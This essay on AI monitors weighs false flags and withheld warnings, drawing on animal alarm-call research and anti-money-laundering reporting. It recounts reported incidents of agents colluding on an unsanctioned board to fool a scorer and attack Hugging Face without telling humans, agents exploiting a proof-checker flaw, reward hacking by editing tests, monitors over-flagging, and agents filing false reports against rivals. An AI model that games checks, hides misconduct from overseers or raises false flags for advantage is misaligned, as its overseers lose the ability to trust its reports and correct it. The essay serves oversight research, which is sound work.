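With the numbers used above and a penalty of 25, it flags runs it thinks are more likely bad than good. A penalty of 40 raises the threshold from 50% to about 88%. An overseer who wants to hear about any run with at least a 15% chance of being bad should set the penalty at about 18.5, close to the bottom of the range. As in the babbler game, the same suspicious glimpse justifies a warning more often where misbehaviour is common, because the run is then more likely to be bad.

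For an AI monitor, a penalty would usually be a low score in training, which makes similar flags less likely in future. The model assumes that training produces a monitor that behaves as if it weighed these rewards and penalties, which may not be true. The model also leaves out the value to the monitor of a good reputation and anything the monitored system might offer in return for silence. Such an offer would lower the highest workable penalty.

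The quality of audits also varies from case to case. Suppose the overseer sets a single penalty of 25. A true flag is then worth raising only if an audit has less than a 40% chance of wrongly rejecting it. For a leaked password that chance is small, and the monitor reports the leak. For a subtle flaw in a statistical analysis it might be 70%, and a monitor that has learned to avoid penalties won't report it, although this is the kind of problem the overseer was least likely to find without the monitor.

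## False alarms and why they pay

The effort an overseer needs to deter false flags depends on why a monitor would raise them. Animals can give false alarms for three reasons. A mistaken caller takes something harmless for a predator. An overcautious caller knows the evidence is weak but calls anyway, because missing a real predator would be much worse than calling for nothing. A deceptive caller has no evidence of danger and gains from the way others react.

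Biologists usually use the term *functional deception*, which leaves open whether the caller intends to deceive. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (Wang, Kong and colleagues, 2023) gives three conditions for it. The signal must belong to the animal's normal repertoire, the animal must give it out of context in a way that listeners are likely to misread, and the listeners' usual response must benefit the caller. An overseer could apply the same definition to an AI monitor without first deciding whether the monitor has intentions.

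### Mistakes and caution in birds

In some bird species most alarms are false. The biologists Gray and Webster reviewed the research in *Biological Reviews* in 2023 and summarised it in an article for The Conversation, *Why prey animals often see threats where there are none*. More than half of the anti-predator responses of greylag goose flocks happen when no predator is nearby. The figure exceeds 70% for the Guianan cock-of-the-rock, a South American bird, and 75% for willow tits and semipalmated sandpipers. The geese lose an average of 19 minutes of foraging to each false alarm.

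These figures are shares of all alarms, so they should be compared with the 85% of flags that were false in the example of 10,000 runs, not with that monitor's 5% false-alarm rate.

Honest mistakes are easiest to recognise where a false alarm would gain the caller nothing. Beauchamp (2010), in *Determinants of false alarms in staging flocks of semipalmated sandpipers*, studied birds resting on the shore at high tide during a migration stop, when they had no food to compete for. Flocks gave more false alarms in poor light, when a harmless shape is harder to tell from a falcon. Larger flocks also gave more, perhaps because each additional bird could make a mistake. But falcons attacked larger flocks more often, so those birds may also have had better reason to be nervous.

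Sandpipers double their weight during the stop, which makes taking off increasingly tiring. According to The Conversation, their false alarms became less common as they grew heavier. Presumably they began to wait for better evidence before flying. Or they may just have got used to harmless disturbances, although Beauchamp points out that this would not explain the effects of light and flock size. Willow tits, at the other extreme, call at most large objects in the air, including aeroplanes, because their predators hunt by ambush and a tit that reacts late seldom escapes.

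A false-alarm rate alone doesn't show whether a monitor's false alarms come from mistakes or from caution, but an overseer can learn more by changing the conditions. The overseer could first give the monitor a fuller record of the same runs, which should reduce mistakes, and then tell it that false flags have become more harmful, which should change how cautious it is.

### Deceptive alarms over food

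Wheeler (2009), in *Monkeys crying wolf?*, tested for deception by varying how much a monkey could gain from a false alarm. He studied a group of 23 to 28 wild tufted capuchins in Iguazú National Park, Argentina, and put pieces of banana on wooden platforms hung in the trees. Observers followed one monkey at a time until the food was gone and noted its "hiccups", the calls capuchins give when they see a cat or a snake. Wheeler counted hiccups as deceptive only if the monkey gave at least two within three seconds. To rule out other explanations, he also required that nothing nearby could have passed for a predator, no other monkey had called in the previous minute, the caller had not just been attacked, and the caller did not behave as if it were in danger.

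In 321 experiments the observers recorded 25 deceptive alarms, and low-ranking monkeys gave 24 of them. High-ranking monkeys have less need to deceive because they can push others off a platform. The caller was within two metres of food in 20 of the 25 cases, compared with about 11 expected if the calls had come at random moments. Monkeys also gave more false alarms when the bananas lay on only a few platforms, which dominant animals could keep to themselves. Contrary to one prediction, less food did not lead to more false alarms.

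Neighbours fled after ten of the calls, and in seven of those cases the caller probably got more to eat. That is a low success rate, but the caller loses very little when a call fails. The numbers are small and come from a single group. An observer might also have missed a real snake, though it is hard to see why that would happen mainly when a low-ranking monkey sat next to bananas it could not reach.

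Wheeler did not conclude that the monkeys meant to deceive. A monkey might have called once while feeding, got food when the others fled, and learned to repeat the call. Or the stress of being kept from food might produce the call, but Wheeler, Tiddi and Heistermann (2014) later tested and rejected that explanation in *Competition-induced stress does not explain deceptive alarm calling in tufted capuchin monkeys*. Learning by association remains possible. It is also the simplest way training could teach an AI monitor to raise false flags, since the flags would only need to be rewarded sometimes.

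The capuchins that hear these calls seem to discount them. *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts* (Wheeler, 2010) compared reactions to hiccups that had no visible cause. Away from contested food, the monkey under observation fled after 12 of 44 bouts of calling (27%). During the banana experiments, it fled after 8 of 105 (8%). The share of bouts after which it only looked around hardly changed, at 25% and 22%. This is roughly what a sensible sceptic would do, since a monkey can look around without giving up the banana. However, monkeys right beside a platform fled more often than those farther away, which fits less well because the closer monkeys had a lot to lose by leaving.

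Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012), in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, then asked whether listeners could hear a difference. After controlling for differences between individual voices, they could not use acoustic measurements to tell real alarms from false ones better than chance. When they played recordings to monkeys away from contested food, the monkeys reacted to 11 of 12 false alarms and 10 of 12 real ones. Listeners therefore appear to judge a call by the situation in which they hear it. But monkeys busy feeding may ignore all signals, in which case their failure to react to alarms has nothing to do with deception.

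Golden snub-nosed monkeys give many more apparently false alarms. Wang and colleagues filmed a band in China's Qinling Mountains during 200 feeding sessions at a site where people provide food. Applying Wheeler's criteria to 7,772 "chuck" calls, they classed 3,915 as deceptive. Another 3,494 were answers to other alarms, 221 were reactions to potential threats and 142 followed attacks by other monkeys. Excluding the answers, only about 5% of the calls were reactions to a potential threat.

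The monkeys gave more of these calls in winter, in bad weather and when many family groups were at the site, which fits competition for food. But a family's rank had no effect, and listeners responded more often in winter and bad weather, when they had most reason to suspect a trick. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the chuck may be a general alert or a sign of distress in a crowd. If so, the callers were not signalling a predator, and most of the 3,915 calls were not false alarms. The capuchin study is smaller but gives better evidence of deception, because it linked the calls to the animals that stood to gain and to the positions where calling could benefit them.

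### The drongo's many voices

Listeners that learn from experience should stop responding to a call that keeps proving false. Flower (2014) found that the fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, avoids this problem by changing the call. Drongos in the Kalahari Desert follow meerkats, pied babblers and other animals, and warn of real predators. But when one of these animals finds something large to eat, a drongo may give a false alarm, wait for the animal to run for cover and take the food. Stolen food makes up 23% of what drongos eat by weight. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* reported that drongos in Flower's earlier research gave false alarms about three times as often as true ones.

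Each drongo has between 9 and 32 alarm calls, most of them copied from other species. In one experiment, babblers took longer to return to their food after a copied alarm than after the drongo's own. In another, Flower and his colleagues played three alarms, 20 minutes apart, to each of 22 babblers that had been given food. The babblers responded for less time by the third alarm when all three were the same, but not when the third was different.

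Wild drongos take advantage of this. In 151 repeated attempts to rob the same target, they changed their call 74% of the time. They changed it more often after a failure, and those that did were then more likely to succeed than those that repeated the call. The statistical support for these last two findings is modest, and drongos that switch may differ in other ways from those that don't. But the babblers' reactions to the recordings show why switching would work.

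The babblers learned to distrust a particular call, but they would have done better to distrust the drongo making it. Flower suggests that a species able to recognise individual drongos could stay suspicious of one that switched calls. An overseer can make the same mistake as the babblers. If a monitor raises a string of false flags about leaked data and the overseer discounts only its flags about leaks, the monitor's flags about sabotage or cheating will be as persuasive as before.

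### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

Babblers and meerkats put up with so many false alarms because a needless dash for cover costs them a meal, while ignoring a true alarm could cost them their lives. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, give the same reason for the deceptive warnings of many other species. The argument can be made exact. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is true, C_false what the listener loses by responding to a false alarm, and C_miss what it loses by ignoring a true one. Responding loses (1 − *q*) × C_false on average, and ignoring loses *q* × C_miss. Responding is therefore better when

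*q* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Web Topics*, a supplement to a textbook on animal communication, explains that doubling all the payoffs doesn't change the threshold. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless response, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. A caller can then give up to 20 false alarms for every true one before its listeners would be better off ignoring it.

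When a drongo gives three false alarms for each true one, fleeing is the better choice if ignoring a true alarm is more than three times as bad as fleeing from a false one. For the snub-nosed monkeys, if their chucks really are warnings, ignoring a true one would have to be more than about 18 times as bad. Both ratios seem plausible when ignoring a true alarm could mean death.

An alarm can be worth heeding and still do the listener very little good. At 20 false alarms to one true, the harm from the 20 needless responses equals the harm avoided by heeding the true alarm, so the listener would do just as well ignoring them all. A deceiver can therefore cancel almost all the benefit of the honest warnings it depends on. The drongos' victims are probably well short of that point, since Flower notes that babblers and meerkats feed more and watch less when a drongo is on guard. However, in the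 model by Turner and colleagues, a caller that misses too many predators is not worth listening to even if it gives few false alarms.

Each response also has its own threshold, which would explain why capuchins near contested food fled less but kept looking around. Suppose an overseer loses 2,000 points by missing a bad run, 100 by halting an agent needlessly and 1 by reading part of a log. The overseer should halt the agent only if the flag has at least a 5% chance of being true, but should read that part of the log if the chance is above 0.05%, assuming that reading it would show whether the flag is true.

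In the example of 10,000 runs, the monitor raised 90 true flags and 495 false ones. If a miss is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary audit, catching the 90 true cases justifies auditing up to 1,800 false flags. The overseer would therefore still be right to audit every flag if someone added 1,305 invented ones.

This assumes that the overseer has time for all those audits. If it could audit only 200 flagged runs, chosen at random, another 585 false flags would cut the number of bad runs it finds from about 31 to about 15. When time is limited, auditing a false flag takes the place of another audit that might have found a bad run, so the overseer should tolerate fewer false flags than the effort of a single audit suggests.

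### Over-flagging in AI monitors

In several measurements from 2026, AI monitors raised many false flags, and mistakes and caution are enough to explain them. The language model that Naagarajan and Streif tested labelled nearly every run a failure because it could not tell failures from successes. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier stopped many harmless actions because its developers had instructed it to lean towards blocking. Neither monitor stood to gain from a false flag, so these results cannot show whether a monitor that could gain from one would raise more.

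A monitor that raises more false flags can still be the better one. At the error rates in the *PreAct-Bench* results, if 80 of 1,000 cases were bad, Gemma3-27B would miss about 11 of them and raise about 138 false flags, while GPT-5.4 would miss about 25 and raise no false flags. An overseer should prefer Gemma if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as an unnecessary audit, as it is with the ratio of 20 used above.

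The same reasoning can favour fewer flags. The second stage of Anthropic's classifier removed most of the false blocks but more than doubled the misses. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, adding that stage is worthwhile unless a miss does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block. That figure is only rough because the miss rates are uncertain. Failing to stop the deletion of a test file falls well below that threshold, but failing to stop the deletion of a customer database may exceed it.

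Incentives could push a monitor well past the amount of caution that its overseer wants. Suppose training rewards it with *B* for a true flag and penalises it by *M* for a miss and *L* for a false flag. A monitor that maximises its score will flag whenever its estimate of the probability that the run is bad exceeds

*L* / (*L* + *B* + *M*).

If false flags carry no penalty, *L* and the threshold are both zero, and the monitor does best by flagging everything. It can do this without being mistaken or dishonest. A developer who scores a monitor only on how many bad runs it catches has set *L* to zero, perhaps without noticing. If an overseer considers a miss 20 times as bad as a needless audit, the monitor's threshold matches the overseer's only when *B* + *M* is 20 times *L*.

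The mix of training examples can have a similar effect even if the penalties are right. A pattern might be three times as common in bad runs as in good ones. If half the training runs are bad, a run with that pattern has a 75% chance of being bad, and the monitor learns to treat it that way. If only 1% of runs are bad in real use, the chance is about 3%. A monitor that carries over what it learned in training will flag many runs that its overseer would not want flagged.

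The case for expecting AI monitors to go further and deceive for advantage is inferred from their incentives. If two systems compete for the same work, can report each other, and know the developer will keep whichever has the cleaner record, each gains from flags against its rival. Such a flag can do damage even if an audit eventually rejects it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts is reasonable when missing a real problem could mean a break-in at another company, but it also lets a false alert stop a competitor's work if the alert is hard to disprove within half an hour.

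Researchers could test this with Wheeler's method by showing a monitor the same harmless records and varying only whether they come from a rival and whether the monitor benefits when the rival loses. If false flags rose only when the monitor stood to benefit, as the capuchins' calls did, ordinary error would be a poor explanation. The experiment should also include records of real misbehaviour, since a monitor might watch a rival more closely and therefore catch more.

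False alarms could also help a system hide one particular run by keeping the overseer busy elsewhere. Even with an honest monitor, an agent that could roughly predict what the monitor would flag could do many harmless things that looked suspicious, and the monitor would flag them all. Besides taking up audits, this might wear people down, as long runs of permission requests seem to have done in Anthropic's test. There is little reason to think that flags would hold people's attention better than those requests did.

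### Fines for silence

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts studied over-reporting by banks under laws against money laundering. Banks watch their customers' transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities, who use the reports to decide what to investigate. A bank risks a fine if it fails to report laundering, but not if it reports an innocent transaction. Takáts showed that raising the fines too far makes banks report transactions that are less and less suspicious, which makes the reports less informative. He argued that the available evidence on enforcement was consistent with this.

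A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. A bank handles 10,000 transactions, of which 100 involve laundering. It finds 100 transactions highly suspicious, and 50 of these involve laundering. Another 900 look mildly suspicious, including 45 that involve laundering, and the remaining 9,000 look ordinary, including five that do. Filing a report costs the bank 1, so it reports a transaction if the probability of laundering multiplied by the expected fine exceeds 1. The authorities can investigate 100 transactions, which they choose at random from the reports, or from all transactions if there are no reports.

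| Expected fine for an unreported case | What the bank reports | Number of reports | Laundering cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | Highly suspicious transactions | 100 | 50 |
| 100 | Highly and mildly suspicious transactions | 1,000 | 9 or 10 |
| 10,000 | Everything | 10,000 | 1 |

Under the largest fine, the bank reports every transaction, including every case of laundering, so the authorities learn no more than if it had reported nothing. An official who looked only at unreported cases would consider the policy a complete success.

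Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example, if the expected fine is 100, a fee of 9 raises the total cost of a report to 10. The bank then reports only transactions with more than a 10% chance of being laundering, and the authorities again find 50 cases. The fee is the same for true and false reports, so nobody has to tell them apart. That would suit an overseer whose audits are poor. But the fee would only discourage reporting without the fine for failing to report, which gives the bank more reason to report a suspicious transaction than an innocent one.

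A bank has to pay staff to prepare each report, which discourages it from filing too many. An AI monitor has little of this restraint because it can write a flag with almost no effort, so even a mild penalty for misses would push it towards flagging everything.

The reports in the example only label a transaction suspicious, but a monitor can also estimate the probability that each run is bad. If those estimates were honest, the overseer could audit the 100 runs with the highest probabilities and find 50 bad ones, however many others the monitor had flagged. However, a monitor that shares the blame whenever a bad run goes unaudited has an incentive to exaggerate all its probabilities. Training can remove that incentive by penalising the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a bad run as 1 and a good one as 0. The monitor then gets the lowest penalty on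 average by reporting its actual estimate. This training requires a set of runs, including unflagged ones, that the developer already knows to be good or bad.

Fines for failing to report laundering also make banks spend more on looking for it. An overseer directly sets how much of the record an AI monitor reads and how much computation it uses, so the overseer can reduce the penalty for misses with less risk that the monitor will stop looking.

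The largest difference is that a bank changes its behaviour when it expects a new fine, while a trained monitor doesn't respond to penalties until somebody retrains it, though the people who run it do. A team that takes the blame for every missed incident, but never for the hours that others waste on false flags, is in much the same position as Takáts's banks, and it can lower the monitor's threshold by changing one setting.

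## Why a monitor or bystander stays silent

An overseer receives false alarms but not the warnings that a system withholds. Biologists expected animals to stay silent and had to explain why they give warnings at all. An animal that gives an alarm call may draw the predator's attention to itself while its neighbours escape. Natural selection would seem to favour animals that keep quiet and benefit from others' calls.

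### Calling for relatives

The biologist William Hamilton gave the best-known answer in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour* (1964). A gene that makes animals call can spread even if calling harms the caller, provided the call protects enough relatives that carry the same gene. The condition, now known as *Hamilton's rule*, is

*rB* > *C*.

Here *C* is what the caller loses and *B* is what a listener gains, both measured in expected offspring. Their relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that both inherited the same copy of a gene from a recent common ancestor. It is 1/2 for full sisters, 1/8 for first cousins and about 0 for unrelated animals. If several animals hear the call, *rB* becomes the sum of *r* times *B* for each listener.

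Suppose a call raises the caller's risk of death by 2 percentage points and lowers each listener's by 1.5 points, and every survivor can expect the same number of offspring. With one sister in earshot, the benefit is 1/2 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is less than 2, so the rule predicts silence. With three sisters it is 2.25, so the rule predicts a call. If the listeners were cousins, it would take eleven of them for the rule to predict a call, and no number of unrelated neighbours would be enough.

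Paul Sherman tested this idea on Belding's ground squirrels in California in *Nepotism and the Evolution of Alarm Calls* (1977). Female squirrels settle near their birthplace, among their mothers, sisters and daughters, while males move away. Sherman had marked the animals and knew many of their family ties. In about 3,000 hours of observation, he recorded 102 encounters with predatory mammals such as weasels and coyotes. The predators stalked or chased 13% of the squirrels that called and 5% of those that didn't, so calling was dangerous. Females called more often than expected from their numbers, and males less often. Females with living relatives nearby also called more than those without, even when the relatives were a mother or sister rather than offspring.

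Sherman could not choose which squirrels had relatives, so females with family nearby may have differed in other ways. Helping relatives also isn't needed to explain every alarm call. He later found that squirrels that gave a different call, used for hawks, were less likely to be caught than those that stayed silent.

Other animals also call less when no relevant listener can hear. In *Avian Alarm Calling* (1986), Gyger, Karakashian and Marler found that cockerels called at hawk-shaped models more often when another chicken was present than when they were alone. Animals may also call less when their listeners already know of the danger. In *Wild Chimpanzees Inform Ignorant Group Members of Danger* (2012), Crockford, Wittig and colleagues put a model snake in the path of wild chimpanzees and found that they were more likely to call if their companions had not yet seen it or heard an alarm.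 Someone who recorded only the calls could wrongly conclude that the quiet animals had seen nothing.

As in Hamilton's rule, an AI caller's silence depends on how much weight it gives to those who would benefit. That weight does not come from relatedness, because no process of breeding has favoured agents that save their copies, even though two agents that run the same model are more alike than any two sisters. An assigned monitor is rewarded for warning the overseer, but a bystander usually has a different task, and its training may have given the overseer's need for a warning almost no weight. Even the slight effort of writing a report could then keep it quiet, however serious the misbehaviour.

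### The agents in the Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of silence among AI bystanders is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The fullest account of what the agents did and thought is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found one another on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Faults in the test made many of their tasks impossible, and together they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

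OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The agents knew at the time, and many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another judged the attack malicious and decided to stay out of it, but did not report it.

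The investigators had an AI model search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that warned humans about the misconduct or considered doing so. The search returned ten passages, and the investigators counted three to six of them as real examples. In each of these, the agent considered warning humans but did not.

METR lists three reasons why agents stayed silent. Some thought reporting was not their task. Some saw no way to report, including one that wrote "We can notify? No user." Agents that made such remarks did not then look for a way. Others treated the message board as the proper authority. One agent found a private key in some logs and called for urgent containment, but it sent the call to the board.

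These reasons come from an AI model's summaries of a handful of cases, so they cannot explain why the other agents never considered a warning. The search could find only thoughts that agents had written down, in transcripts that ended on 13 July and were missing a little of the activity. The model that searched them also made mistakes elsewhere in the investigation, so it could have overlooked a few more agents that hesitated. It is less likely to have overlooked a warning that reached someone at OpenAI, because the company remained unaware of the breach for a week.

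Risk to the agent that reports does not explain the silence well. A report might have ended an agent's chance of passing by cheating, but agents on the board repeatedly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They could also object to each other's plans. When one agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher for access to data, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent complied. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* notes that agents sometimes asked one another what was allowed. They could raise doubts this way, but only with other agents.

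The agents may not have thought of the humans. The investigators found that agents often reasoned about evading automatic security checks but very seldom about hiding from people, and they do not list an agreement to keep quiet among the reasons for the silence. If the agents did not think of the humans, punishing concealment would do little to prevent a similar silence. Training may also have taught the agents to respond to an obstacle by finding a workaround instead of telling people. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly exploited their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and sometimes earned rewards for it.

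None of the 1,200 agents reported. If each had independently had a 0.5% chance of reporting, the probability of no reports would have been about one in 400. Either the chance was much smaller than that or the agents' decisions were not independent. Their decisions were unlikely to be independent because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same model and all of them could read the same board, so whatever kept one quiet probably kept many others quiet too.

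Being in a group may also have changed how the agents behaved. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* warns that a group does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members. An agent that reports misconduct when working alone may therefore not report it when working among hundreds of others that treat it as normal.

The case is a poor guide to how often AI bystanders in general stay silent. The main model was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and OpenAI says the models ran with reduced safeguards. Most of the agents also took part in the attack, so reporting it would have meant reporting their own actions too.

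An assigned monitor might have done better. OpenAI later judged that its monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in if they had covered those tests. That conclusion is easier to reach in hindsight, but it fits the idea that a system is more likely to warn when warning is its task than when it would have to interrupt another task to do so.

### The mathematics agents that protested

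A swarm of agents at Google DeepMind behaved very differently. The company had set out to study how agents collaborate, and it described the swarm in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (2026). Clark recounts in *Import AI 472* that 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. They could post on a public board, message one another privately and read every accepted proof in a shared library. Their instructions forbade cheating.

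In the first hour the agents solved 37 problems honestly. Then one found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and the method for exploiting it spread through the library. Within 27 minutes the cheating agents had used it to pass off the remaining 34 problems as solved.

Nine of the 100 agents exploited the flaw without much hesitation, and five joined in after first holding back. Another 24, which DeepMind classed as whistleblowers, refused and protested. The other 62 stayed silent because they never noticed the cheating. Of the 38 agents that knew, 24 (63%) spoke up, which is a fairer measure of willingness to speak up than 24 of 100.

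The protests took many forms. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes one agent that checked the accepted proofs, worked out what had happened and privately told three others that they had been "swindled". Another confirmed the flaw with its own test, declined to use it, posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Others boycotted the work or demanded that the organisers take credit away from the agents that cheated. Some of the cheating agents also reported the flaw. The 24 include agents that protested in any of these ways, so fewer may have tried to reach a human.

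None of it stopped the cheating. The agents sent complaints through a feedback tool that they thought reached the organisers, but nobody was reading it during the run. One of the agents that changed sides had noticed that others cheated without consequences, and reasoned that the threat of punishment "now appears to be a bluff". When a report goes unanswered, the overseer misses that warning, and other agents may also conclude that nobody enforces the rules.

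Several differences could explain why these agents protested and OpenAI's did not. They ran a different model, had an explicit ban on cheating and could see where to complain. OpenAI's agents also had instructions that ruled out other ways of passing, so a rule alone was evidently not enough. The incentives also differed, because each mathematical problem closed for good once an agent had submitted an accepted proof. Every cheat therefore took work away from honest agents, whereas on OpenAI's message board one agent's discovery could help all the others cheat. The mathematics agents had a reason to complain about their rivals, as two competing monitors would, though in this case the complaints were true.

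At least one agent guessed that the problems were a test of its alignment, and an agent that suspects this may protest more readily than it would in ordinary work. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, which makes a fluke less likely but does not distinguish between these explanations. An experiment could test for rivalry by keeping the model and the flaw the same while letting every agent claim credit for every problem. If the protests then disappeared, rivalry was probably the cause.

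### Giving agents a way to report

Many of OpenAI's agents started to cheat because they had tasks they could not complete. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested whether agents in a similar position would report a faulty task if they had an obvious way to do it. The experiment used nine programming problems with faulty tests, most of which rejected correct solutions. An agent could *reward hack*, which here meant writing the expected answers into its program or editing the tests.

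Gomez varied whether agents had an *escalation channel*, a tool for reporting a fault to an independent authority, and whether they had a written policy that prohibited reward hacking. Eight models from five developers each made 45 attempts under every combination, so each row of the table covers 360 attempts.

| What the agents had | Attempts with reward hacking | Attempts with a report |
|---|---|---|
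| Neither | 23.6% | No channel |
| Channel only | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy only | 9.7% | No channel |
| Channel and policy | 5.3% | 26.4% |

A brief instruction against reward hacking, without the channel or the policy, left the rate at 16.9%. The channel alone cut the odds of reward hacking by about half, and the policy alone cut them by about three quarters. Together they cut the odds to roughly a ninth, about what one would expect if their effects were independent. The policy also made agents use the channel more, perhaps because it made clear that the alternative was forbidden. Agents solved about as many problems with both measures as with neither, so they were not using reports as an excuse to give up.

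The experiment also shows that agents can have concerns they don't report. In 44% of all attempts, agents expressed concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments. They mentioned a concern in the submitted answer in only 12%, although nothing prevented them. An overseer who reads only the submitted answer would miss most of these concerns.

The reports would still have helped an overseer who also read the reasoning. Among the 720 attempts with a channel, an AI judge that read the reasoning and comments identified the fault in 275, and the reports revealed it in another 73. Neither did so in the other 372, just over half.

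Silence in such a channel is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Even with both measures, agents filed no report in about 74% of attempts, although every set of tests was faulty. If an overseer thinks a set of tests is as likely to be faulty as sound, and agents never report sound ones, silence should lower the probability of a fault only from 50% to about 42%.

Of the 154 reports, 153 named the real fault. But agents with a channel never worked on problems with sound tests, so the experiment could not measure how often they would report a fault that wasn't there. The instructions also told them that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so the effect of the channel cannot be separated from that of the advice. With both measures, six of the eight models stopped reward hacking entirely, but two Gemini models continued. One of those two hacked more often with either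 measure alone than with neither.

These agents were reporting defects rather than other agents. A defect report accuses nobody and gives the agent a way out of a task it cannot properly finish. A report about another agent can harm that agent and benefit a rival, and Gomez cites experiments by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. The 99% accuracy should not be expected to hold for reports about other agents.

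Others have tried to give agents a way to report their peers. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) covered the September 2026 opening of a hotline that encourages agents to report each other. Sizov (2026), in *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного* ("AI agents can now inform on one another"), describes two reporting channels. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, built the first, which is for agents that can read web pages but cannot send messages. An agent puts its report into the address of the page it requests. The second is for agents with full internet access and also takes reports from people.

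A hotline removes one of the three reasons METR found for staying silent. It does not help when an agent thinks reporting is not its task or is content to raise the matter with its peers. Agents also have to know that the hotline exists, and those in the incident did not search for a way to report. An overseer can do more by naming the hotline in the agent's instructions and stating that using it is part of the job.

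### What makes a model report people

Experiments on *whistleblowing* by AI models suggest the same. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) gave models ordinary office tasks in which they came across staged evidence of misconduct. The models had tools such as email but no instruction to report anything. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model could attempt to whistleblow without the user's approval by emailing a regulator, a journalist or an internal office, or by saving a copy of the evidence somewhere it had no permission to put it.

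Model families varied widely in how often they did this. A line in the instructions urging the model to act morally raised the rate substantially. A more complex task lowered it, as did extra tools and a detailed workflow, which gave the model more obvious alternatives.

The drop in reporting on complex tasks is consistent with some agents telling themselves that reporting was not their job. An agent absorbed in difficult work may notice misconduct and carry on, and an overseer can see least for itself when the work is difficult. Additional tools also reduced reporting, whereas the extra tool in Gomez's experiment increased it because that tool was for reporting. In both cases, agents tended to do what seemed to be the normal next step in their surroundings.

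An overseer therefore cannot assume that a model's reporting rate on one job will hold on another. The same model may readily report misconduct when given a short task and a reminder about ethics, but fail to report it when given a long checklist. The staged cases also differ from the overseer's usual problem because the suspected wrongdoers were people rather than AI systems, and a report could mean going outside the organisation.

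### The case for and against unprompted reports

People debating whether AI systems should report wrongdoing on their own initiative often conflate two kinds of reporting. The first is sending confidential information to an outsider against the wishes of the people the system works for. The second is telling the overseer, through a channel the overseer provides, that another system is misbehaving, which doesn't require the reporting system to breach confidentiality or defy anyone. Many of the objections to AI whistleblowing apply mainly to the first kind.

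*AIs as Whistleblowers* argues for training AI systems inside AI companies to report misconduct they encounter in other work. As AI takes over research, employees may no longer see daily operations closely enough to notice wrongdoing, but the systems doing the work will see them closely. People also risk their careers when they report, and a warning given only to the system's user is no help if the user is the culprit. Finally, bystanders provide a second line of defence if someone has disabled or corrupted the assigned monitor.

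According to the essay, such reports are likely to be most useful against human wrongdoers for now, because people can inspect and correct an AI system directly when it is at fault, unless future systems learn to resist. The Hugging Face incident is a strong counterexample, because people can correct a system only after they learn that something is wrong, and OpenAI took a week to find out. A report from any one of the 1,200 agents could have shortened that delay.

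False alarms are the most serious practical objection to reporting, including internal reporting. A bystander usually sees only part of what happened and may not know who authorised it. Suppose agents carry out a million runs and witness real misconduct in 100 of them. If they report half of those cases and wrongly report one in 1,000 of the other runs, the overseer receives 50 true reports and about 1,000 false ones. *AIs as Whistleblowers* acknowledges this danger and proposes that a system should first look for an innocent explanation. In its example, a system sees that someone has removed three safety tests, checks the history, finds that better tests replaced them and files no report. This would reduce false alarms, but each check takes time from the agent's own task, and looking for an innocent explanation could also lead the agent to explain away real misconduct.

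Secrecy creates a harder trade-off. To report a user without alerting them, a system may need a private space to keep evidence and a way to hide some of its reasoning from that user. The essay acknowledges that a misaligned system could use the same space to scheme. It recommends keeping the space open to monitors and to the people who review reports, but that works only if the wrongdoer is not one of them.

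Anthropic does not currently want its models to whistleblow. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, a safety document that the essay quotes, calls such behaviour unintended. It recommends against deployments that combine powerful tools with information that could reasonably look like evidence of serious wrongdoing by an institution. This policy is cautious about outside disclosure, where one mistaken report could ruin somebody's career. But it would do harm if training against outside disclosure also made models less willing to tell their overseer about another agent. No experiment described here has tested for this effect.

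Slavkovik and colleagues propose to settle in advance which reports count as legitimate. Their scheme has a ladder of authorised channels, from an internal compliance office to an independent auditor and then a regulator. A system starts at the bottom and may go higher if the matter is urgent or the lower level fails. Someone checks that its claim is coherent and that reliable evidence does not contradict it. The scheme replaces the reporter's identity with a pseudonym and records every attempt to look up that identity. It treats disclosure through any other channel as unauthorised.

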